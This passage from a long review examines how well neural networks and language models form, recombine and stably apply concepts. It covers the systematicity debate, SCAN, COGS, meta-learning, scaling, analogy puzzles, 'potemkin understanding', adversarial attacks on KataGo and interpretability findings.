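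A more serious limitation is that the games are orderly. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, nothing changes while the player thinks, and a game ends when the player reaches a fixed goal. Each game is itself a short program, so a short set of rules can describe it exactly. This suits a model that writes down rules, just as a world built from EMPA's own vocabulary suited EMPA. Many everyday concepts are less orderly. No short list of rules separates fair from unfair treatment, and evidence about whether a colleague is trustworthy arrives slowly and is often misleading.

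Recent models are less consistent on looser tasks, such as the gavagai test, where they did not reliably work out which features of the invented creatures mattered. Astra's result refutes the claim that current AI cannot form new concepts from little experience, at least for concepts that consist of exact rules and while the record of the game stays available. It leaves open how well such models learn concepts with vague boundaries or from noisy evidence. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas, so it will not settle that question either.

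## Recombining known parts in new ways

A new concept is most useful to a learner who can combine it with what she already knows. Once a child knows what skipping is, she can skip backwards or skip twice around a tree without another lesson. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of separately learned parts. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known argument that neural networks are badly suited to it.

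### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity. It resembles Evans's generality constraint, but Evans was saying what it takes to have a concept, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing a fact that a theory of the mind has to explain. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, set out the argument in roughly these steps:

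1. Human thought is systematic. Everyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind should explain it.
3. A symbolic system explains it. Such a system represents the sentence as a structure with separate symbols for Ann, Bill, Claire and introducing, so it already has everything it needs for the rearranged sentence.
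4. A neural network does not explain it. A network can represent the whole sentence as one pattern of activity without representing Ann or Bill separately, so a pattern for one sentence does not guarantee a pattern for the other.
5. Neural networks therefore cannot replace symbolic theories of thought. At best they describe how a brain carries out the work of a symbolic system.

The same reasoning applies to inference. A symbolic system can infer "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" from "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" by replacing Ann's symbol with "someone". It can infer "Ann introduced someone to Claire" by replacing Bill's symbol in the same way. A network that has learned to draw one of these conclusions may be unable to draw the other.

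Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the fourth step with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If R means "sees", these are "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bill", "Bill sees Ann" and "Bill sees Bill". A grammar in which any name can go on either side of R explains why every speaker has all four sentences. A list of the sentences is the simplest way to store the language, and a speaker with that list would never make a mistake, but it does not explain why every speaker has all four, because a list of three would work just as well.

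A grammar can also have gaps. If a rule allows only *a* to come first, the language excludes bRa and bRb. But someone has to add that restriction, so the symbolic explanation works by default rather than by necessity. In 2014, Steven Phillips and William Wilson found this unsatisfying and looked for a stricter version in category theory, a branch of mathematics.

People have drawn two claims from the argument. The first is that neural networks do not recombine what they know systematically. The second is that even if a network does behave systematically, nothing in its design explains why. Goodale and Mascarenhas insist that the original dispute was about explanation, since Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system and would then behave like one. Most of the experiments since have tested behaviour.

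### Smolensky's reply

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered in 1987 and 1988. He agreed that symbolic systems get systematicity almost automatically and that networks do not, but he thought a special kind of network could have it. Such a network would have to represent who did what to whom using only lists of numbers, which is difficult. If a network simply adds the numbers for John to the numbers for Mary, it gets the same total for "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John".

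Smolensky solved this by multiplying each word by its role in the sentence before adding. Suppose John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), while the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Multiplying every number for a word by every number for its role gives a small grid, called a tensor product. Adding the two words' grids gives a different result for each sentence.

```
John saw Mary      Mary saw John

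    1  0               0  1
    0  1               1  0
```

Each grid holds the subject in its left column and the object in its right, so the network can recover both. It can also put any word in its vocabulary into either role, which makes it systematic in the way Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

However, Smolensky had to build this scheme into the network. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that showing how a network could be systematic does not explain why minds always are. An ordinary network does not have to use such a scheme, and the networks behind today's language models are not built with it. If they represent words and roles separately, they must have learned to do so.

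### Early tests of behaviour

In 2018, Brenden Lake, who had also worked on the Omniglot characters, and the linguist Marco Baroni turned the thought experiment into a practical test. Their paper, *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions.

| Command | Correct actions |
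|---|---|
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

They trained recurrent networks, which were then the usual type for language, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. Even 4% of the commands, or about 840, were enough for 93%. The networks did far worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. After training on all commands that took up to 22 actions, the best network was right on only 20.8% of those that took more.

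In the test closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples, the networks learned "jump" only by itself, but learned every command for the other actions, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". They then had to carry out "jump twice" and other combinations with "jump". Lake and Baroni wrote that the networks "fail spectacularly" at this kind of generalisation. When they later repeated the test with a transformer, the type of network that modern language models use, it was wrong 99.27% of the time.

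The networks did much better on the same test with "turn left", getting up to 90.3% correct. A likely reason is that turning left is also part of many other commands, such as "walk left", so the action appeared in many contexts during training. Jumping appeared only in isolation, although that one command made up about a tenth of the training.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) had networks translate sentences closer to ordinary English into logical formulas. A noun might appear only as the subject of a sentence in training and then as the object in the test. Networks scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of combination and 16–35% on new ones. In 2021, Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised a transformer's accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81% by changing basic settings, such as when training stops. Poor results on such tests can therefore reflect how researchers trained a network rather than what it can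 learn.

### Training a network to recombine

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) changes the training of a standard transformer but not its architecture. Its method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on many small learning problems so that it becomes better at learning. Each problem is an invented language. The network receives some examples and a question as input and must answer in coloured circles.

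| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |
| zup fep | ? |

Here "fep" means the colour before it appears three times, "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it. The answer to "zup fep" is therefore yellow yellow yellow, although "zup", like "jump" in SCAN, has appeared only alone. Harder questions combine several rules. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "blicket" gives green red green and "kiki" then moves the blue to the front, so the answer is blue green red green.

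The network trained on 100,000 of these problems, each with its own rules and meanings. "Dax" might mean red in one problem and green in the next, or be a rule, so the network had to work out the meanings from its input every time instead of memorising them. It had only 1.4 million parameters. The test used a language that had not appeared in training, and the network's weights stayed fixed throughout.

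Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who saw 14 examples and answered 10 questions.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |

The network's scores in the table come from sampling its answers according to the probabilities it assigned them. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best training run scored 100%. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as treating "fep" as the name of a colour. But Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in the training data, about as often as people made them, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the network and people solve the problems in the same way.

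A version of the method also worked on parts of the older tests. It reduced the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" commands and from 6.08% to 0.87% on new uses of words in COGS. The network still got every one of SCAN's longer action sequences and COGS's new sentence structures wrong. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new problem resembles the training problems, even if the particular question is unlike the examples that come with it.

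*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes similar success on a different task. A network learned rules about colours and animals from examples in its input and applied them to pairs it had not seen. Like people, it learned better when similar examples were grouped than when they were mixed.

### Small changes that break the trained network

Lake and Baroni presented their result as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this claim on the version of the network that generalised best. They randomly generated 100 new instructions in the same invented language and tried each with every possible pairing of words and colours. The network followed 51 correctly under every pairing, 24 under some and 25 under none.

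The network often got the instruction "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" wrong. With the meanings above, the answer is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red. The network gave this answer for 46% of the pairings, or a correct answer for 70% if one also accepts another way of grouping the words. It had no trouble with an almost identical instruction that began with "zup" instead of "dax". Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the examples might be causing the errors. When they shuffled the examples, the figures rose to 64% and 86%, so the order explained some of the errors but not all of them.

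The choice of colours also affected the network, although it should make no difference. The network got this instruction right 62% of the time when the word that had appeared only by itself meant green, but only 16% of the time when it meant yellow.

The most striking failures came from a change to the rule for "fep". In training, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times in that range, though less reliably for longer answers. It could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times, even when its input contained the whole answer to copy. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a network on a set of rules that never produced exactly four circles. That network could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, though it had practised with three and five.

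These results are strong evidence against calling the network "perfectly systematic". They are weaker evidence against Lake and Baroni's more cautious conclusion, in which they acknowledged that the network would fail on problems unlike those in its training. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new questions, but they strongly suspect that people would do better. It is hard to imagine someone who can learn to repeat a colour eight times but not nine. Testing people on the longer instructions would be useful, though, because people made mistakes on about a fifth of the original questions.

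They also object that Lake and Baroni tested only behaviour. Even a network with a perfect score would be in the same position as the speaker with the list of four sentences, unless someone could explain why this training makes a network systematic.

### Whether larger networks recombine better

Special training may be unnecessary if networks learn to recombine known parts once they are large enough and have enough data. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) tested this with artificial tasks made from separate parts. Each part was a set of numbers, and adding several parts together produced a rule for turning inputs into outputs. The number of possible tasks grows very quickly, from 560 when choosing three parts out of 16 to more than 900,000 when choosing six out of 32.

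Researchers trained simple networks, with no special design for handling parts, on some combinations of parts and tested them on others. With enough training combinations and enough neurons, the networks did almost perfectly on the unseen ones. With 16 parts in groups of three, they scored between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect prediction. Results were similar whether the researchers specified which parts to combine or gave the network examples of the task. The number of training combinations needed grew more slowly than the total number of combinations.

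Redhardt and colleagues have a mathematical explanation for why a network might learn the parts. Memorising every combination requires a number of neurons that grows exponentially. A network that handles the parts separately needs a number of neurons that grows roughly in proportion to

1/√ε + M

where *M* is the number of parts and ε is the error one is willing to accept. Doubling the number of parts therefore no more than doubles the size of the network. As the number of parts increases, learning them becomes much cheaper than memorising their combinations. Neural networks seem to favour simple solutions, so this could lead them to the right one. But the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, and nobody has proved that training will find it.

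The training data must also include every part, and no group of parts may appear only with each other. Rare parts cause errors. SCAN's "jump" test breaks a similar condition, because "jump" appears only on its own in the training data. People still pass such tests, presumably because they know from other verbs how words like "twice" work and assume that a new verb will behave the same way. Meta-learning gives a network a similar prior.

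Coverage may explain why other researchers have had less success with scale. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that image models generalised better when trained on a greater variety of combinations, but not when only the amount of data increased. *COGITAO* (2025) reports no noticeable improvement on visual puzzles when networks grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters, but the training set stayed at 100,000 examples, so the larger networks saw no more combinations than the smaller ones. The largest network was also tiny compared with a language model.

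Size made a large difference in a harder task, but did not solve it. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) trained transformers to turn one grid of digits into another by shifting rows and columns and rotating small blocks. They argue that SCAN is too easy in one respect, because each command names the actions and their order. In their task, the network has to find the actions itself, and one move can hide or undo the effect of another.

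| Network | Ordinary test | Moves that interact | Hardest third of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 25.8% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| 88 million parameters | 79.6% | 55.3% | 15.8% |

The hardest third of the problems required 9 to 12 moves, while the training examples had at most 9. But the networks also did worse on shorter problems when the moves interacted. When Qi and colleagues limited the interactions, or revealed all but the last move, scores returned to about the level of the ordinary test. A network can therefore succeed on SCAN without much of the ability that planning requires.

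### Working one step at a time

A network can also appear to recombine its knowledge when it has only found a shortcut. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, using short sequences of operations on strings of letters. For example, one operation sorts the letters, another keeps only the vowels, and a third returns the most common letter. If the most common letter is a vowel, many orders of these three operations give the same answer. A network that has learned one order can then get an unseen order right without recombining the operations.

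Small transformers that gave only a final answer scored at or near 0% on unseen sequences when none computed the same function as a sequence in the training data, even with just two operations. When every unseen sequence had an equivalent in the training data, accuracy rose to about 80%. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that many earlier reports of compositional generalisation in such models may come from how researchers built the tests.

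Transformers that wrote out the result of each operation did far better. They were close to perfect on new sequences of the same length as those in training, with or without equivalents. They did worse on sequences of quite different lengths, and when an operation appeared in positions it had rarely occupied in training. Writing out the steps therefore makes recombination much easier, but models still need varied training data.

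The networks in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments also answered in a single pass, yet they succeeded, possibly because the parts they had to combine simply add together. In a sequence of operations, each operation needs the result of the one before, so a network that answers in a single pass has to compute all of these results internally.

Models can have the same difficulty with facts stored in their weights. A model may know that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, yet be unable to say immediately when Barack's wife was born. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and trained them until they could connect pairs of invented facts in this way. They then taught the models 2,000 new facts. The models could often use a new fact as the first link in a chain, but needed a lot more training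 to use one as the second.

A reasoning model can avoid much of this difficulty by writing "Barack's wife is Michelle" before looking up Michelle's date of birth. Each step is then a kind of task it has often practised. This may be one reason reasoning models did much better than earlier models on unfamiliar puzzles.

### Tests of pretrained language models

SCAN and COGS no longer work as intended for large language models. Their designers relied on controlling exactly which combinations a network was trained on. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* that a pretrained model's training text may already contain the supposedly new combinations.

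Xu and colleagues instead showed models all the examples and asked for a program that would reproduce them. Each input was a string of four letters, and each letter controlled four cells of a 4 by 4 grid. A model that noticed this could write a short program with one rule per letter. Otherwise it had to list all 16 examples. Scores ran from 0 for listing everything to 100 for finding the separate rules. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter controlled a row, 57.1 for square blocks, 27.3 for columns and 0.7 for randomly chosen cells.

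The structure was equally simple each time, so the layout must have determined whether o3-mini detected it. Text presents a grid row by row, so each row is easy to pick out as a unit. The model resembled a person playing the number game without the right hypothesis in mind. It made almost no mistakes with the random cells because it wrote out nearly every example individually, as the speaker with the four-sentence list would.

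Another way to prevent a model from relying on familiar combinations is to use nonsense words. In *DecompSR*, McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of where things were (for example, A is to the left of B and B is above C) and asked where one thing was in relation to another. In one version, invented words replaced the words for directions. The models first saw several descriptions with these words, each paired with an ordinary English version, and had to work out what the words meant.

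| Steps needed | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 37% | 99% | 51% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% | 83% | 38% |
| 5 | 29% | 14% | 65% | 34% |
| 10 | 21% | 10% | 52% | 26% |

McPheat and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a failure of systematicity. But the nonsense words already cut accuracy sharply on one-step questions, which involve no chain of relations. They roughly halved o4-mini's accuracy whether the question took one step or ten. This suggests that the main problem was learning the new words rather than combining them. Changing the names of the objects, by contrast, made little difference to either model.

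The results in ordinary English are better evidence that models have trouble combining parts. GPT-4o understood single sentences almost perfectly but got only 21% of ten-step questions right, not far above guessing. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o translated each sentence into a formal statement and a logic program combined them, which gave the right answer to about 90% of ten-step questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled much longer chains without a logic program, but their accuracy also dropped significantly at 50 steps.

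A model may also represent the parts of an idea without using them well. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 12 small, freely available models on what adjectives imply. For instance, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. No model scored above 43 out of 100, and several scored 33, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Yet probes could predict the right answer from the models' internal activity more often than chance. Dhar and colleagues did not intervene on that activity to test whether the models used any of this information.

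The language models in these tests all date from 2025 or earlier, so none of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026. The only language-model result that Goodale and Mascarenhas mention on Lake and Baroni's invented language is 58% for GPT-4, a model from 2023. McPheat and colleagues did not try the nonsense directions on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The nearest evidence about the late-2026 models is GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a player has to combine separate discoveries into a plan. The games also require much more than recombination, so they cannot replace a controlled test.

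### Behaviour and explanation

The experiments mainly test the claim about behaviour. Ordinary neural networks have recombined what they know in several kinds of task, without any built-in symbols, when their training covered enough combinations or gave them practice in recombining. The strong form of the claim, that they cannot do this, is therefore false. But a weaker form is true, because training can leave a network with gaps that no person seems to have. The SCAN network could follow the commands "jump" and "run twice" but not "jump twice", and Fodor and Pylyshyn said that no mind in nature has gaps of this kind.

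Those gaps also support the claim about explanation, since they show that a network's design does not make it systematic. Redhardt and colleagues come closest to offering an alternative explanation. They found that when their networks generalised well, a simple probe could identify the separate parts of a task from the networks' internal activity. When the networks failed, this information faded in the deeper layers, even if the researchers had stated the parts explicitly in the input. Together with the theorem about size, this suggests that networks become systematic because, with varied enough data, representing the parts separately is the most efficient way to do the task.

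This explanation depends on the learner's experience as well as its design, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted one that applies to every human mind. It could still be right about people if every child's experience is varied enough. Lake and Baroni note that children are not born with an adult's ability to combine ideas and seem to improve between infancy and preschool, which would be consistent with this explanation. But they do not claim that children learn the way their network did, and the evidence from artificial tasks is far from enough to explain human development.

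The argument linking concepts to risk depends on what AI systems can do, so only the claim about behaviour bears on it directly. A system that reliably recombines its knowledge could be very capable even if nobody can explain why it does so. But without an explanation, it is hard to predict which combinations it will get wrong.

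## Whether learned concepts hold steady

A child's concept of a zebra would be of little use if it worked only at the zoo where she learned it. Science News quotes Melanie Mitchell as saying in 2024 that reliability in new situations is "the core of what understanding actually means". The argument linking concept learning to AI risk depends on the assumptions that the highest intelligence needs stable concepts and that current AI does not form them.

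### Familiar problems in unfamiliar settings

Mitchell and Martha Lewis designed their shuffled-alphabet puzzles to test a 2023 claim by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu that GPT-3 solved most kinds of letter puzzle better than the average student. A solver with a general idea of "the next one in order", as in the change from *abcd* to *abce*, should be able to apply it to any order. Lewis and Mitchell moved up to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the models the new order along with each puzzle.

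Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared three models with 263 people on letter puzzles that used normal and altered alphabets. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. Unlike people, the models did much worse with altered alphabets than with the normal one. Puzzles with added complications, such as reversed or doubled letters, were difficult for everyone. With one complication, people scored 36% and GPT-3 33%.

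A second test used grids of numbers with one missing, such as the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 _. In the original version, the gap is always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position or replaced the digits with symbols.

| | Original | Gap moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

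The models had no trouble with unfamiliar symbols here, but their scores fell by more than 30 points when the gap was moved. GPT-4 correctly identified the gap's position in nine out of nine trials, so it had not misread the grid. One plausible reason for the drop is that a puzzle with the gap in the last cell can be solved by continuing a sequence, which is what models are trained to do in pretraining. Answer order also affected GPT-4. When it had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a third, it got 16 of 18 right if the correct story came first and 11 of 18 if it came second. People showed no such effect.

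Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. To find the letter two places after *k* in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver must first locate *k*, and language models of the time were bad at counting through a list. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run programs, which it used only to look up the positions of letters.

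But the experiment changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. Ordinary GPT-4 was told to give only the answer, while the version that used programs usually wrote out its reasoning at length, so the reasoning may have helped as much as the counting. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets. Under either explanation, GPT-4 had a usable idea of "next in order" but could not reliably apply it when it had to answer immediately.

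Newer models can do much better. Long, Xu and Parhi tested five models from 2026 on Webb and colleagues' 1,200 shuffled-alphabet problems in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026). In the harder half, the letters are two places apart.

| Model | Adjacent letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot) | 90.5% | 85.3% |
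| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, in the earlier study | – | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4 can carry this concept over to a new alphabet, but the weaker language models cannot do so reliably. When asked to repair a faulty sequence with letters two places apart, Qwen succeeded 3% of the time and GLM 7%.

All the problems use the same shuffled alphabet, which has been public since 2023, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. Long and colleagues did not give the models the same problems in the ordinary alphabet, so it is unclear how much of GLM's difficulty comes from the unfamiliar order. GPT-5.4 had almost no room to improve. The human score comes from online volunteers who earned $3 for up to ten minutes' work, and people with more time or a better reason to be careful might score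 higher.

Success on letter puzzles doesn't guarantee success with other analogies. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a test involving the meanings of words. In 2024, Claude 3 matched people on this test, but GPT-4 and Meta's largest Llama model did not.

### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed an ABAB poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names such cases after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

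Their argument begins with why exams work for people. An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and also write haikus that are wrong in the same way. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that says whether each possible example is valid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if, for every interpretation *f* that a person might have,

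f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies that f = f\*

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every question in *S* correctly but departs from the correct interpretation, *f\**, elsewhere. An exam that is valid for people is therefore valid for a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do.

To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they misjudged whether something was an example of it about 28% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. They also failed 40% of the time both when producing an example that met certain conditions and when editing one.

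The paper gives the first of these rates as 55% because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing scores 100%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the problem look bigger. The post then halves all three rates, although the paper doubled only the first, so its figures for the other two are too low.

The post's other objections are stronger. Nobody gave people the same tasks, and students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, which would mean that a definition isn't a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answered this by also requiring a model to judge several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept. Models that passed this stricter test were only slightly more reliable in their later answers. The post's author suspects that people would fail less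 than 20–30% of the time. That seems likely for rhymes, but less so for the psychological concepts, where models had to detect biases in Reddit posts and match the opinions of hired experts.

Another of their tests avoids most of these problems by comparing a model with itself. The model writes an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judges which it is in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%, compared with only about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning helped less when the models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. In that test, o3-mini's grades were wrong by its own standards about a third of the time.

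A follow-up with newer models found that the problem had not gone away. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct. Some models then chose a different answer to their own question. To compare tests with different odds of agreeing by luck, Mancoridis and Hitzig calculated

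consistency = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the six tests about examples and properties of a concept, the models averaged between 0.60 and 0.91.

In medicine, the more consistent models were less reliable. Even among models with equal scores on medical exam questions, the more consistent ones repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified. A perfectly consistent model had about three times the odds of repeating a mistake as a model with chance-level consistency.

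Much of this came from a single test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges that answer. A model that approves its own incomplete reasoning may also leave out a safety warning when advising a patient. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their scores do not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. The comparison also covers only ten models, and within any one model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes. The comparison does show that a model can apply a concept the same way every time and still have the concept wrong.

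### Go programs with a blind spot

The clearest example of an unstable concept comes from KataGo, the strongest freely available program for the board game Go, which plays far better than any person. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Playing well requires judging which groups are safe, and KataGo learned to do this by playing an enormous number of games against itself.

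Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games. It discovered a strange strategy in which it lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of its stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses the whole ring at once.

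Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions considered. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacking program won 97% of the games. The attacking program still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits. Yet amateurs beat the attacking program at ordinary Go. Human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The strategy also works against several other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

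Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix this. The first, part of KataGo's official training since December 2022, was to start a small share of the practice games from positions containing rings. For the second, the researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's type of network, to see whether the network type caused the weakness.

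| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks the programs had practised against, but not against new variations on the ring. Finding the variation that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the computing used in the nine rounds. The transformer program also lost to ring attacks. Still, the defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attacker in the table's first row won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

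KataGo's developer gave a likely explanation in a forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Rings rarely form when KataGo plays itself, so it has little experience of them, and what it has learned about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough. Rings can also differ in many ways, such as their size, how solidly their stones connect and whether they enclose safe space, so each round of practice covers only a few of the possible cases. KataGo's failure resembles that of the networks that could repeat a colour eight times but not nine. It judges safety very well for the shapes it usually encounters, but it hasn't learned a rule that works for any shape.

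Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, the gift attack, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the capture. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the rule. His best guess is that the network over-generalised, because the rule almost never matters.

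A novice can learn to deal with rings from a short explanation, and the variations that defeated the retrained programs look much the same to people. The human concept is more stable in this respect. A person who lost a big group this way would also be more careful in the next game, whereas KataGo's weights do not change between games. But nobody can copy a human champion and train an opponent against the copy for millions of games, so people may have blind spots that no one has found. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not cover later versions.

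### Evidence from inside networks

Even experts watching KataGo's ordinary games would have had little reason to doubt that it understood groups. Because ordinary behavior can hide such flaws, researchers also look inside networks. If a language model has a single concept of smallness, they should be able to find something inside it that activates for both "small" and the French "petit", and changing it should change the model's answers in both languages.

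This is hard to find in single neurons, the units of a network, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first one's activity as a sum:

activity ≈ a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2 + …

The list may contain millions of features, but only a few have a strength *a* above zero at any moment. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they forced the feature to stay on, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature influenced its answers.

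Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method in 2025 to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model relied largely on the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. Replacing the features for "opposite" with ones for "synonym" made the model give a synonym instead, whichever language it was using. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller model. This is good evidence that larger models reuse some concepts across languages instead of learning them separately for each one.

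The method can make a model's concepts look cleaner or less complete than they are. A feature that seems to match one concept in the 20 examples that activate it most strongly may respond to other things when it is less active. Gaps in a feature's responses may come from the tool rather than the model. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues found a feature for words beginning with "s" that did not respond to "short". A more specific feature for that word had absorbed the information about its first letter, so the gap did not mean that the model lacked that information.

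Changde Du and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people group things. They repeatedly showed models three objects and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they calculated a map that places similar objects close together. Its 66 dimensions mostly had recognisable meanings, such as being an animal or food, and its groups resembled those in a map based on human answers. But the map is based only on the models' answers, so a model with a very different internal organisation could produce the same one.

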